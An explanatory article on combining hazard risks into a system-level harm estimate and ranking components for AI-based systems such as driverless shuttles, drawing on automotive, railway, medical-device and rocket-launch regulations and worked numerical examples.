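# System-level and component-level risk assessment of AI systems under a limit on the overall probability of harm

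## Harm, hazards, components and the example used throughout

System-level risk assessment estimates how likely a whole system is to cause harm, from all causes together. Component-level risk assessment examines the system's parts one at a time to find how much each adds to that likelihood. Both are established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and developers of systems that contain AI, such as driverless cars, have adopted them. The two are used together when a safety requirement sets an overall limit, which is the highest probability or rate of harm allowed for the whole system, for example one serious injury per million hours of operation.

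To judge whether the whole system is safe enough, a developer working under such a limit combines the risks of all hazards into one estimate, the system-level figure, and compares it with the overall limit. To decide what to repair first, the developer needs a component ranking, which orders components or their failures by priority for mitigation.

Ranking a system's hazards does not show whether the system is within its limit. If every hazard became ten times as likely to injure someone, the ranking would stay the same, but a system that had been well within its limit might now far exceed it. The overall probability of harm, in turn, does not show which components to repair, because a probability of twice the limit could come from one bad sensor or from twenty mediocre components.

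A worked example from the car industry shows the gap. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. In the example, whose numbers are illustrative, the car comes upon a vehicle that has stopped partly in its lane. A simulation put severe or fatal injuries from this one scenario at 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The car as a whole had to do better than human drivers, who caused 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The design therefore failed by a factor of more than seven, but the estimate did not show how to fix it. To find out, the engineers ran a sensitivity analysis, which measures how the estimate changes when each input is changed. The risk depended mostly on the car's own speed, and more accurate control of the car would have reduced it very little.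 The engineers then limited how much faster the car may travel than the traffic in neighbouring lanes.

### Harm, hazard, component, failure

Much of the vocabulary goes back to ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, note that the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 counts only injury to people. Two teams using different definitions could therefore report different but correct figures for the same vehicle. In what follows, harm means injury or death, or other damage that the requirement names.

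A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. Putze and colleagues give the example of a car following a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors do not detect the ice properly, so the car keeps its usual distance, which is the hazard. The car has done nothing unusual, but many hazardous behaviours are omissions. If a plate then slides off, that is a hazardous event, and if it hits the car and injures a passenger, the injury is the harm. Some standards call the collision itself a hazard, but Putze and colleagues prefer not to, because a hazard earlier in the chain of events leaves room for emergency braking.

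The assessment also needs to separate hazards from their causes. Needless braking is one hazard, but Werling and colleagues list four different causes for it: a programming error, a flipped bit in a chip, a wrong classification by a learned model, and a leftover error in the filter that smooths the sensor readings. They list the hazards first and leave the causes for later, which keeps the list of hazards short. Rain, for instance, makes a late braking reaction more likely, but in their scheme it does not change the harm from the resulting collision, so it needs no separate entry in the first list.

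A component is a part that someone assesses on its own, such as a detector, a planner, a language model or a human supervisor. The boundaries between components are partly a choice. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Pai treats the image model, the software that prepares its images and the software that counts its detections as a single component. An earlier analysis of the same system put the counting in the braking controller. The choice of boundary determines whether a component failure means missing the sign in one image or failing to detect the sign at all.

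A component fails when it stops providing a function that its requirements call for, or operates in some way other than as required. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) distinguishes a failure from a fault, which is a software flaw that causes a failure when the system encounters it. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure. Because failure is relative to requirements, a hazard can also exist without a failure. A planner that does exactly what its designers specified has not failed, even if they specified too small a gap between vehicles, and Khlaaf insists that safety engineers must look for the harm a system does while meeting its specification. Interaction hazards are hazards that arise only from the way sound components work together.

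### Risk and its parts

ISO/IEC define risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Khlaaf illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with a language model that produces text biased against some group. The biased output is a hazard, and the risk is a judgement about that hazard, for example that its severity is critical and its likelihood is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

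Severity is how bad the harm is. Werling and colleagues use three levels (light injury or worse, severe injury or worse, death) and keep a separate rate for each, so that no number of light injuries counts as equivalent to a death. Once a requirement is set for a given level, the calculation uses only the probability or rate of harm at that level. All the shuttle calculations below work this way.

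ISO/IEC divide the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Exposure is how often the system meets situations in which a hazard can cause harm, and it can outweigh the other factors. Werling and colleagues give the example of a tree that falls between the car and the vehicle ahead. The car does not react, so its failure probability is 1. But they estimate that such an event occurs only about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour of driving on German motorways, and with a 1 in 10 chance of severe injury, the harm rate is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. They accept that risk and build nothing to reduce it.

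Putze and colleagues argue that a driverless car's exposure depends partly on the system as well as the road, because a car whose route planner prefers motorways, or whose system works only in traffic jams, will spend more time behind trucks. An exposure figure from ordinary drivers' trips may therefore be wrong for a driverless car, and the developer has to recheck it for the specific system.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures have been applied. It is never zero for a real product, and ISO/IEC calls a product safe if its risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC also warns that a measure against one hazard can create another. For example, a vehicle that brakes at the faintest sign of a pedestrian will hit fewer pedestrians but throw more passengers out of their seats.

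### Rates per hour and probabilities per encounter

"One in a thousand" means nothing for safety until one knows a thousand of what. Some functions act only when a situation calls for them, as when another car suddenly cuts in. For these, Werling and colleagues multiply four numbers:

harm rate = rate of the situation × probability of failure in it × probability that the failure leads to a collision × probability that the collision injures someone

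The first number is a rate per hour. The other three are probabilities per encounter, per failure and per collision, so the product is also a rate per hour. For functions that act all the time, such as keeping a distance from the truck in front, the failures are instead given as a rate per hour, and the situation as the share of driving time it takes up. The rest of the product is the same.

One can also start from an acceptable rate of harm and use the formula to find how often the car may fail to react. For the partly blocked lane, Werling and colleagues assume that the situation arises once in 50 hours, or 0.02 times an hour, that a car which fails to react always collides, and that 1 in 10 collisions is fatal. A car that never reacted would cause 2 × 10⁻³ deaths per hour. If the developer accepts 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour from this scenario, the car may fail to react in at most 5 encounters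 out of 10 million.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has separate tables for rarely used functions and functions in constant use. In the tables as reproduced in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, the strictest level allows fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 10,000 demands for a rarely used function, and fewer than 1 in 100 million hours for a function in constant use. Both limits represent the same level of safety integrity, so a developer who substituted one for the other would be off by a factor of 10,000.

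Pai's aircraft example can be misread in a similar way. The component may miss a No Entry sign in fewer than 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations, yet Pai's requirements allow the model to miss the sign in 10% of images. Both requirements can hold because the component checks 12 images on each approach and confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least 6. The component therefore misses the sign only if the model misses it in 7 or more images. If each image has a 10% chance of a miss and the misses are independent, the probability of this is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. However, Pai concedes that successive frames of one video are not independent.

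### Random hardware failures and systematic faults

IEC 61508, as quoted in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification*, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. The failure rate may stay constant through a part's useful life, or it may change while the part is new and again when it is old. Engineers can look up these rates in databases, and they can fix the failure by replacing the part.

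*Systematic failure* (2014), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines a systematic failure as one tied "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, manufacturing process, documentation or similar factors can remove. All software failures are systematic, since a new copy of a faulty program has the same fault.

Learned models belong here too. A trained model that no longer learns returns the same output whenever it gets the same input, as Pai notes, so if it misses a pedestrian in one image, it will miss that pedestrian every time it gets that image. Anyone who wants a system-level figure therefore has to explain what it means to say that such a model fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

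Khlaaf thinks the question has no good answer. She considers it technically infeasible to measure software as if it failed at random, and unhelpful because doing so doesn't uncover the design flaws that cause the failures. The problem is worse for learned models, because their designers decide how a model learns but not what it learns.

The reply in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* is that the randomness lies outside the software. The program always fails on a certain input, but the world may supply that input at random. Pai turns the same thought into a definition. Take every possible input, note which ones the model gets wrong, and add up the probabilities with which those inputs occur:

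P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

Here Pr(x) is the probability of input x, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. If a detector misses every pedestrian behind an open umbrella and no one else, and 1 pedestrian in 1,000 is behind one, its miss probability is 1 in 1,000.

Pai's definition seems sound, and without something like it a learned component would have no number to contribute to the total. But Khlaaf's complaint is partly right. The 1 in 1,000 figure contains no information about umbrellas, so it doesn't help with the repair. It also depends on the weather, so the same detector would miss more people in a rainier town. A failure probability for a learned component is therefore only as good as the description of its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to operate.

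In practice, developers quantify only some kinds of failure. Werling and colleagues calculate the rate of random hardware failures from the known failure rates of parts, and they use driving data to estimate how often the perception system misses something. For ordinary programming bugs, they rely on strict development procedures because, they say, there is no broadly accepted statistical method for measuring software reliability. The injury rate from their simulation does not account for bugs.

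### An invented shuttle

The rest of the discussion uses a hypothetical driverless shuttle bus as its example. All its numbers are invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic simple. The overall limit is 10⁻⁶ serious injuries or deaths per operating hour, or an average of one per million hours.

Two detectors watch for pedestrians. One works from camera images and the other from lidar, which measures distance by laser. The shuttle brakes if either of them reports a person in its path. A planner decides when to move into traffic, and a door controller opens and closes the doors. The shuttle has four hazards:

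| Hazard | Components | What is known | Rate of serious injury or death per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle does not brake for a pedestrian | Camera detector, lidar detector | A pedestrian steps into its path 0.1 times an hour; each detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000; half of the joint misses cause harm | 0.1 × probability that both miss × 0.5 |
| The shuttle enters too small a gap in traffic | Planner | Harm rate given directly | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
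| The shuttle brakes hard for no reason | Camera detector | False alarms cause this 10⁻³ times an hour; 2 cases in 10,000 cause harm | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A door closes on a passenger | Door controller | Harm rate given directly | 10⁻⁷ |

The first row has the same form as the product that Werling and colleagues use for short-lived situations, except that a single factor of one half covers both collision and injury. On its own, either detector would miss a pedestrian about once in 10,000 operating hours (0.1 encounters an hour times 1 miss in 1,000). In a busy town centre with ten encounters an hour, the same detector would miss a pedestrian every 100 hours.

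The rate in that row is unfinished because the two miss rates alone do not determine the probability that both detectors miss the same pedestrian. That probability also depends on whether the detectors tend to miss the same people, that is, on whether their failures are dependent.

The camera detector appears in two rows, once for missing people who are there and once for detecting people who are not. Making it more sensitive will probably lower the first rate and raise the third, so ranking the four hazards does not by itself rank the components.

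## What a limit on overall harm requires

To apply the shuttle's overall limit of 10⁻⁶ serious injuries or deaths per operating hour, engineers have to agree on which harm counts and to whom, the unit of exposure, the operating conditions, what the rate averages over, and how certain the developer must be that the limit is met. Two engineers who settled these points differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same vehicle.

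### The parts of a limit

Deaths are rarer than serious injuries, so a limit on deaths alone must be lower to be equally strict. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, contains an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. This is a tenth of the shuttle's limit, but the two limits would allow the same number of deaths if one in ten of the people whom the shuttle seriously harmed died.

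A limit on overall harm can count the people harmed or the harmful events. A crash that kills four passengers adds four to a count of deaths but only one to a count of fatal crashes. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the European Commission's research centre, accepts either count and lets manufacturers measure exposure in kilometres or trips instead of hours.

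The unit matters most for slow vehicles. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows 6.7 deaths per billion kilometres for a shuttle that averages 15 km/h, but only 1.7 for a vehicle that averages 60 km/h. A passenger crossing town cares about the risk of the trip, and the limit allows four times as much risk for the same trip in the slow shuttle. An operator could also lower the hourly rate by leaving shuttles switched on at the depot, unless the requirement excludes idle hours.

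The operating conditions determine which harms are counted. If a shuttle's operational design domain excludes snow, its figure includes no crashes in snow, provided that the shuttle does stay out of snow. The Commission therefore requires a driverless vehicle to recognise the boundaries of its domain and stop safely when it reaches one. If a shuttle fails to detect that snow has started, the resulting risk counts toward the total.

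A system can meet the limit on average while far exceeding it in some conditions. Suppose that the shuttle spends 1% of its hours in heavy rain at night, when it causes serious harm at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and that its rate in all other hours is 3 × 10⁻⁷. The average is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the limit, but the rate on rainy nights is fifty times the limit. Similarly, a fleet with many well-maintained shuttles can meet the limit on average even if a few shuttles with misaligned sensors exceed it.

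The limit also needs a confidence level. A developer might estimate a shuttle's harm rate at 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour but be unable to rule out 3 × 10⁻⁶. The shuttle passes if its best estimate must be below 10⁻⁶, but fails if the developer must have 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10⁻⁶. The Commission asks manufacturers to report the uncertainty of their results, but it doesn't set a confidence level for its 10⁻⁷ figure.

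### One limit for the total or one for each hazard

A requirement that no hazard may cause harm more often than 10⁻⁶ per hour is much weaker than an overall limit of 10⁻⁶. Ten hazards at 9 × 10⁻⁷ each would all pass, yet together they would cause harm at 9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, nine times the overall limit. (Aviation's well-known figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition, so it is a limit of the weaker kind.)

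Whether the shuttle meets a limit on each hazard also depends on how finely the engineers divide their list. If the shuttle caused harm at a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour by entering gaps that were too small, it would fail. If the engineers then listed left turns and right turns as separate hazards, each at 8 × 10⁻⁷, both would pass, even though the shuttle was the same. Splitting a hazard doesn't affect whether the shuttle meets an overall limit, because the sum stays the same.

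In 2016, the United States moved from separate risk limits for rocket launches to a single one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, had allowed at most 30 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties per launch from each of three hazards: falling debris, the release of toxic substances, and distant blast waves, which can shatter windows far from the launch site. Expected casualties are the average number of people a launch would kill or seriously injure if it could be repeated many times. The FAA replaced the three limits with a limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ on their sum.

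A rocket at the old limits for all three hazards would have had a total of 90 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties, so the FAA barely changed the highest total it would accept, but it did change which rockets pass. A rocket with 50 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties from debris and almost none from the other two hazards would have failed the old test, while a rocket at all three limits would have passed despite being nearly twice as dangerous. Both pass under the single limit, and an operator can accept more debris risk in return for less toxic risk. But the operator needs a sound method for adding up the risks from each hazard.

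The FAA kept the collective limit when it rewrote its launch rules in 2020. The current rule, 14 CFR 450.101, settles most of the open points listed above. The harm is death or serious injury, and the unit is one launch, from liftoff to orbit. The limit of 10⁻⁴ covers the public on the ground and at sea. Staff of neighbouring launch sites have a separate collective limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. For aircraft, the FAA sets a limit of 10⁻⁶ on the probability that dangerous debris hits an aircraft.

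Even this precise rule has two gaps. An expected casualty count of 10⁻⁴ can mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty or a 1 in a million chance of a hundred, and both count equally against the collective limit. The limit also applies to each launch separately, so the risk per year grows with the number of launches. A hundred launches at the limit add up to 0.01 expected casualties.

### Where the number comes from

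One of several ways regulators and engineers can justify a limit is to base it on the system being replaced. French railway engineers require a new system to be, as a whole, at least as good as an equivalent existing one, a principle they call GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*). For a driverless metro line, the measured harm rate of the old line becomes the overall limit. The new line may injure more people with its doors than the old one did, as long as it injures correspondingly fewer in collisions. GAMAB works badly when nothing comparable exists, and it allows a bad safety record to continue.

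Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held in 2017 that the state should license driverless vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. BMW's requirement that its traffic-jam system do better than human drivers is an example. The difficulty is choosing which human drivers to compare against. The average includes drunk drivers and people looking at their phones, so a vehicle can beat the average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

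Another approach starts from natural mortality and so needs no existing system to compare with. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it under the name minimum endogenous mortality. In developed countries, the death rate is lowest among children of about 5 to 15, and the method puts it at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year. (Child mortality in Western Europe has since fallen below the reference value, so anyone who recalculated the limit today would get a stricter one.)

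This limit protects an individual, so converting it to an hourly rate requires knowing how long that individual is exposed. The limit allows 4 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour of riding for a commuter who spends 250 hours a year on the shuttle, but only 5 × 10⁻⁹ for an attendant who spends 2,000 hours a year on board, so the developer has to design for the attendant's rate.

British safety law also requires employers to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, so meeting a numerical limit is not enough by itself. An employer may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year as normally intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. The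 duty to keep reducing risk matters most between these two levels.

A fleet of 250 shuttles that runs a million hours a year exactly at its limit would cause one serious injury or death a year. If a better sensor cost €100 per shuttle per year, the operator would spend €25,000 a year. If the sensor prevented half of the harm, the operator would be spending €50,000 for each serious injury or death prevented, which few people would call disproportionate. The duty would therefore require the operator to buy the sensor, even though the fleet meets its limit without it.

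### The European rules for driverless vehicles

The Commission's regulation covers shuttles in a predefined area, vehicles that drive a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. It limits total risk by comparison with existing traffic and includes an optional numerical criterion. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, which the Commission defines as an increase in the overall risk to occupants and other road users compared with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

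The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria for the residual risk, but it must consider accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of technology, where this information is available. The figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour appears only in a footnote, as a value that manufacturers "could" consider for market introduction. The Commission derived it from accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU, and lets manufacturers use other measures if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable.

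Ciuffo and colleagues stress that the footnote is only an example, and they would prefer a threshold for each kind of service. They suggest comparing a driverless shuttle with buses, a robotaxi with taxis and a self-parking car with ordinary parking. They note that an average over all road transport gives little information about any one of these. If no data exist on a truly comparable service, the manufacturer can use expert judgement or another method instead of data on a different service. Two manufacturers can therefore work to different limits under the same regulation.

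The regulation refers to competent and careful drivers, but its 10⁻⁷ figure is based on all drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that people involved in fatal crashes do not represent the average careful driver. In a hypothetical example, human drivers cause ten deaths in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, and drunk and speeding drivers account for four of the deaths but only 5 million of the hours. The remaining drivers cause six deaths in 95 million hours, or 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A vehicle that just met the footnote's figure would cause deaths at a rate about 60% higher than theirs. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that manufacturers choose a stricter threshold to compensate for this weakness in the data.

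Besides meeting the threshold, a vehicle must behave as the Commission prescribes in particular scenarios. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. The residual risk comes from situations these rules don't cover, mostly unusual conditions. Ciuffo and colleagues want manufacturers to combine these remaining risks into one figure and compare it with the threshold, but they warn that simply adding the risks up can mislead. The simulation method they describe weights each scenario by how often it occurs.

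In March 2026 the European Commission took a step toward allowing self-parking cars to be approved in unlimited numbers. Until then, driverless vehicles had been capped at 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds an annex for self-parking cars but does not change the annex that contains the 10⁻⁷ footnote, so that figure remains in the version consolidated on 24 March 2026.

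The new annex limits self-parking cars to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path, rather than keep collisions below a set rate. Nobody can confirm a collision rate of zero by testing. In practice, the approval authority chooses pass and fail criteria for a set of test scenarios, and a car that passes them all may still hit someone once in a hundred million hours.

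#### The objection to old data

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, criticised the draft of the 2022 regulation on this point. It objected that a manufacturer might judge a self-parking car against decades-old national data that combined different kinds of vehicle, and that road safety could then get worse. ETSC wanted recent data for the service and area in question. It also wanted the criteria to cover serious injuries as well as deaths, require greater safety than in existing traffic, and become stricter over time.

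The objection to old data is strong because road safety changes over time. The EU aims to halve road deaths and serious injuries between 2021 and 2030. If it succeeded and traffic volumes stayed the same, a vehicle that only matched the 2020 death rate would be twice as dangerous in 2030 as the traffic around it. The Commission nevertheless kept the phrase "existing accident data" and did not require the data to be recent. In non-binding guidance, Ciuffo and colleagues partly support ETSC's position by suggesting that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice.

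The drawback of recent local data is that they contain very few deaths. If a town's buses run 200,000 hours a year and cause 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the town will see one death every 50 years on average. Five recent years of data would most likely show no deaths, which would give a useless limit of zero. A single death in that time would make the buses look ten times as dangerous as they are. A manufacturer can reduce the problem by pooling recent data from many similar towns, or by counting serious injuries, which are more common. Including serious injuries, as ETSC demands, would therefore also make its demand for recent data easier to meet.

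ETSC also objected to manufacturers setting the safety level for their own vehicles. It acknowledged that the approval authority reviews the manufacturer's choice, but it wanted regulators to set the level and manufacturers to show that they meet it. The Commission did not adopt this proposal in 2022. Under the 2026 annex, authorities can choose the test criteria for self-parking cars, a smaller power than setting the acceptable rate of harm.

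#### The UN regulation of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists it as UN Regulation No. 185. According to UN News (2026), an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must prove this with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of a fixed series of tests.

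These accounts do not attach a rate of harm to the benchmark. A proposed wording for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept, without favouring a particular method. A careful driver is a better standard than an average one, for the reasons Ciuffo and colleagues give, but accident statistics do not record which drivers were careful. A manufacturer that wants a rate has to derive one from assumptions about human behaviour, and the authority has to assess those assumptions as well as the vehicle.

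### Medical devices and the judgement of overall risk

Medical device manufacturers follow ISO 14971:2019, an international risk management standard. They estimate the risk of each hazardous situation, reduce it where necessary and compare the remaining risk with criteria they set in advance. If a risk is still too high and they cannot practicably reduce it further, they may accept it on evidence that the medical benefit outweighs it.

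Once they have dealt with every risk in this way, they must judge the device's overall residual risk. The standard requires this step because risks that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together, and not only because they add up. For example, an infusion pump might have twelve alarms, each of which an engineer would approve when reviewing the hazard it protects against. But nurses who hear alarms all day may begin to ignore them.

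ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to have criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the level and the method of judging overall risk, which doesn't have to produce a number at this step. A manufacturer may add up probabilities in a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, or ask clinicians who know the device to review all the remaining risks together. Either way, the manufacturer must take the device's benefits into account. A 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm could be acceptable for a pump that keeps a failing heart going but would be far too high for a thermometer.

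This flexibility suits products that differ so much in what they do for patients. It also means that readers cannot learn a device's probability of harm from a statement that its overall residual risk is acceptable, or compare two such statements without knowing the criteria behind them. Enforcing a limit of the form "no more than x" would require adding x to the manufacturer's criteria.

### Who bears the risk

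A total can fall while the risk to one group rises. Take another shuttle, for which the engineers can choose between hard and gentle emergency braking. Hard braking throws standing passengers off their feet, and gentle braking stops too late for some pedestrians. These are its invented rates of serious injury or death per hour:

| People at risk | Hard braking | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
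| Pedestrians | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |

Both settings meet a limit of 10⁻⁶, and gentle braking has the lower total risk. But it more than doubles the risk to pedestrians, who do not benefit from the shuttle.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has raised this objection to the positive risk balance. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and, with William Widen, in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he argues that fewer deaths overall do not make a vehicle acceptably safe if it shifts risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians.

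The Commission's definition of unreasonable risk does not prevent such a shift, because it refers to the overall risk to occupants and other road users. Other parts of the regulation offer some protection. One rule forbids the system to put occupants' lives above those of people outside the vehicle, but it is part of the requirements for emergency manoeuvres and sets no rate. The braking requirements are more concrete. For a vehicle with standing passengers, the Commission assumes a deceleration of only 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in, but 6 m/s² when the vehicle has to avoid a pedestrian or cyclist. It thus accepts some collisions with other vehicles to keep standing passengers from falling, but does not accept collisions with pedestrians or cyclists for the same reason.

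The usual reply to Koopman's objection is to keep the limit on total harm and add other limits. For launches, the FAA sets a collective limit of 10⁻⁴ expected casualties and also limits each member of the public's probability of death or serious injury to 10⁻⁶ per launch. Without the individual limit, one person living close to the launch pad could bear the entire 10⁻⁴. An individual limit is practical for launches because the FAA knows roughly where people are at the time. A shuttle operator does not know which pedestrians cross its route every day, so a limit for pedestrians as a group is easier to apply.

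Separate limits for each group can increase total harm. In the example, a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁷ for pedestrians would rule out gentle braking and so lead to one more serious injury or death per ten million hours. Someone who counts every person equally will find that hard to defend. But passengers choose to ride and benefit from the ride, while pedestrians have no say. An operator also has a commercial reason to favour paying passengers, and a limit on total harm alone would let it do so. A separate limit for people outside the vehicle therefore seems justified, even if total harm is somewhat higher.

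It is harder to decide how many groups should have separate limits. Children, wheelchair users and e-scooter riders could each claim their own, but every further division leaves less data for checking the rate. For small groups, a developer can test specific scenarios instead of estimating a rate. ETSC asked for such scenarios when it objected that the draft EU tests dealt mainly with other vehicles and did not systematically include wheelchair users or e-scooter riders, whom a town shuttle would meet regularly.

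## Combining hazards into one figure

To find the shuttle's system-level figure, the engineers multiply along the chain of events from trigger to injury to get a rate of harm for each hazard, and then add the rates of the four hazards. Multiplying can make the figure far too low, but if the list of hazards is complete, any error from adding makes it too high.

### From trigger to harm

The shuttle brakes hard for no reason 10⁻³ times an hour, and 2 cases in 10,000 cause serious harm. Suppose that these figures come from a longer chain. Shop windows reflect sunlight into the camera 0.1 times an hour, and the camera detector mistakes 1 reflection in 100 for a person. A passenger is standing on 1 in 5 of these occasions, and hard braking seriously injures a standing passenger 1 time in 1,000:

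0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

Every number after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of an event given that certain other events have happened. Engineers write P(B | A) for the probability of B given A, and the rule for two events is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Using a probability with the wrong condition can make the whole product wrong. Passengers might be standing during 20% of all operating hours but during 80% of the evening rush, when the sun is low and the reflections occur. An engineer who used the 20% figure would calculate a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ when the true rate was 8 × 10⁻⁷.

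Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in the NASA manual *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, give the example of a spacecraft that leaks hydrazine, a rocket fuel. For an explosion to happen, the leak has to be large enough and the fuel then has to reach something that ignites it. They tell analysts to include the condition in each event's description. The last event then reads "explodes, given a leak of sufficient size", so that nobody looks up the probability of an explosion for leaks in general.

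For the pedestrian hazard, the probability that both detectors miss is the camera's miss probability times the probability that the lidar misses a pedestrian whom the camera has missed. The lidar's known miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is an average over all pedestrians. It is the right number here only if the lidar does no worse with the people the camera misses, that is, if the misses are independent. In that case the hazard's rate is:

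0.1 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

If the lidar missed everyone the camera missed, one factor of 10⁻³ would become 1, and the rate would be 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the overall limit.

### Adding hazards that can overlap

The probability that at least one of two events happens is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term is subtracted because adding P(A) and P(B) counts twice the cases in which A and B both happen. Leaving the term out gives a result that is either exact or too high, so the sum is an upper bound whether or not the events are independent.

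With more hazards, the exact formula subtracts the overlap of every pair, adds back the overlap of every three, and so on, alternating between subtraction and addition. It has 15 terms for four hazards and more than a million for twenty. Engineers usually keep only the sum of the individual probabilities, which *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) describes as the most conservative upper bound.

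For rare events, the sum is also nearly exact. In any given hour, the shuttle has a 4 × 10⁻⁷ probability of causing serious harm by entering too small a gap and a 2 × 10⁻⁷ probability of causing it by braking needlessly, which add up to 6 × 10⁻⁷. If the two are independent, the probability of both in the same hour is 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the sum overstates the probability of at least one by about one part in 7.5 million.

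The sum can be useless for common events. Ten hazards with a probability of 0.2 each add up to 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. If the hazards are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend a more accurate method once the sum exceeds 0.1.

The shuttle is nowhere near that point, so its engineers can simply add the four rates:

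5 × 10⁻⁸ + 4 × 10⁻⁷ + 2 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁷ = 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is three quarters of the limit of 10⁻⁶, so the shuttle passes.

The sum also gives the expected rate of harm over any length of time. In a million hours of operation, the expected number of serious injuries or deaths across the fleet is 0.75. The probability of at least one is lower, about 53%, because some periods of a million hours would have two or more. Expected numbers add up exactly, even when hazards depend on each other, as long as the engineers count each injury under only one hazard, so the overlap terms don't matter for a limit on the average rate of harm.

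### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with one event and branches each time something can go well or badly. For a pedestrian who steps in front of the shuttle, with independent misses, the branches are:

| What happens | Rate per hour |
|---|---|
| The camera detector reports the pedestrian | 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999 |
| The camera detector misses, the lidar detector reports | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 9.99 × 10⁻⁵ |
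| Both miss, no serious harm | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Both miss, serious injury or death | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Each encounter ends in exactly one branch, so the branch rates add up to the initial rate of 0.1 encounters per hour. Comparing the sum with that rate checks the arithmetic.

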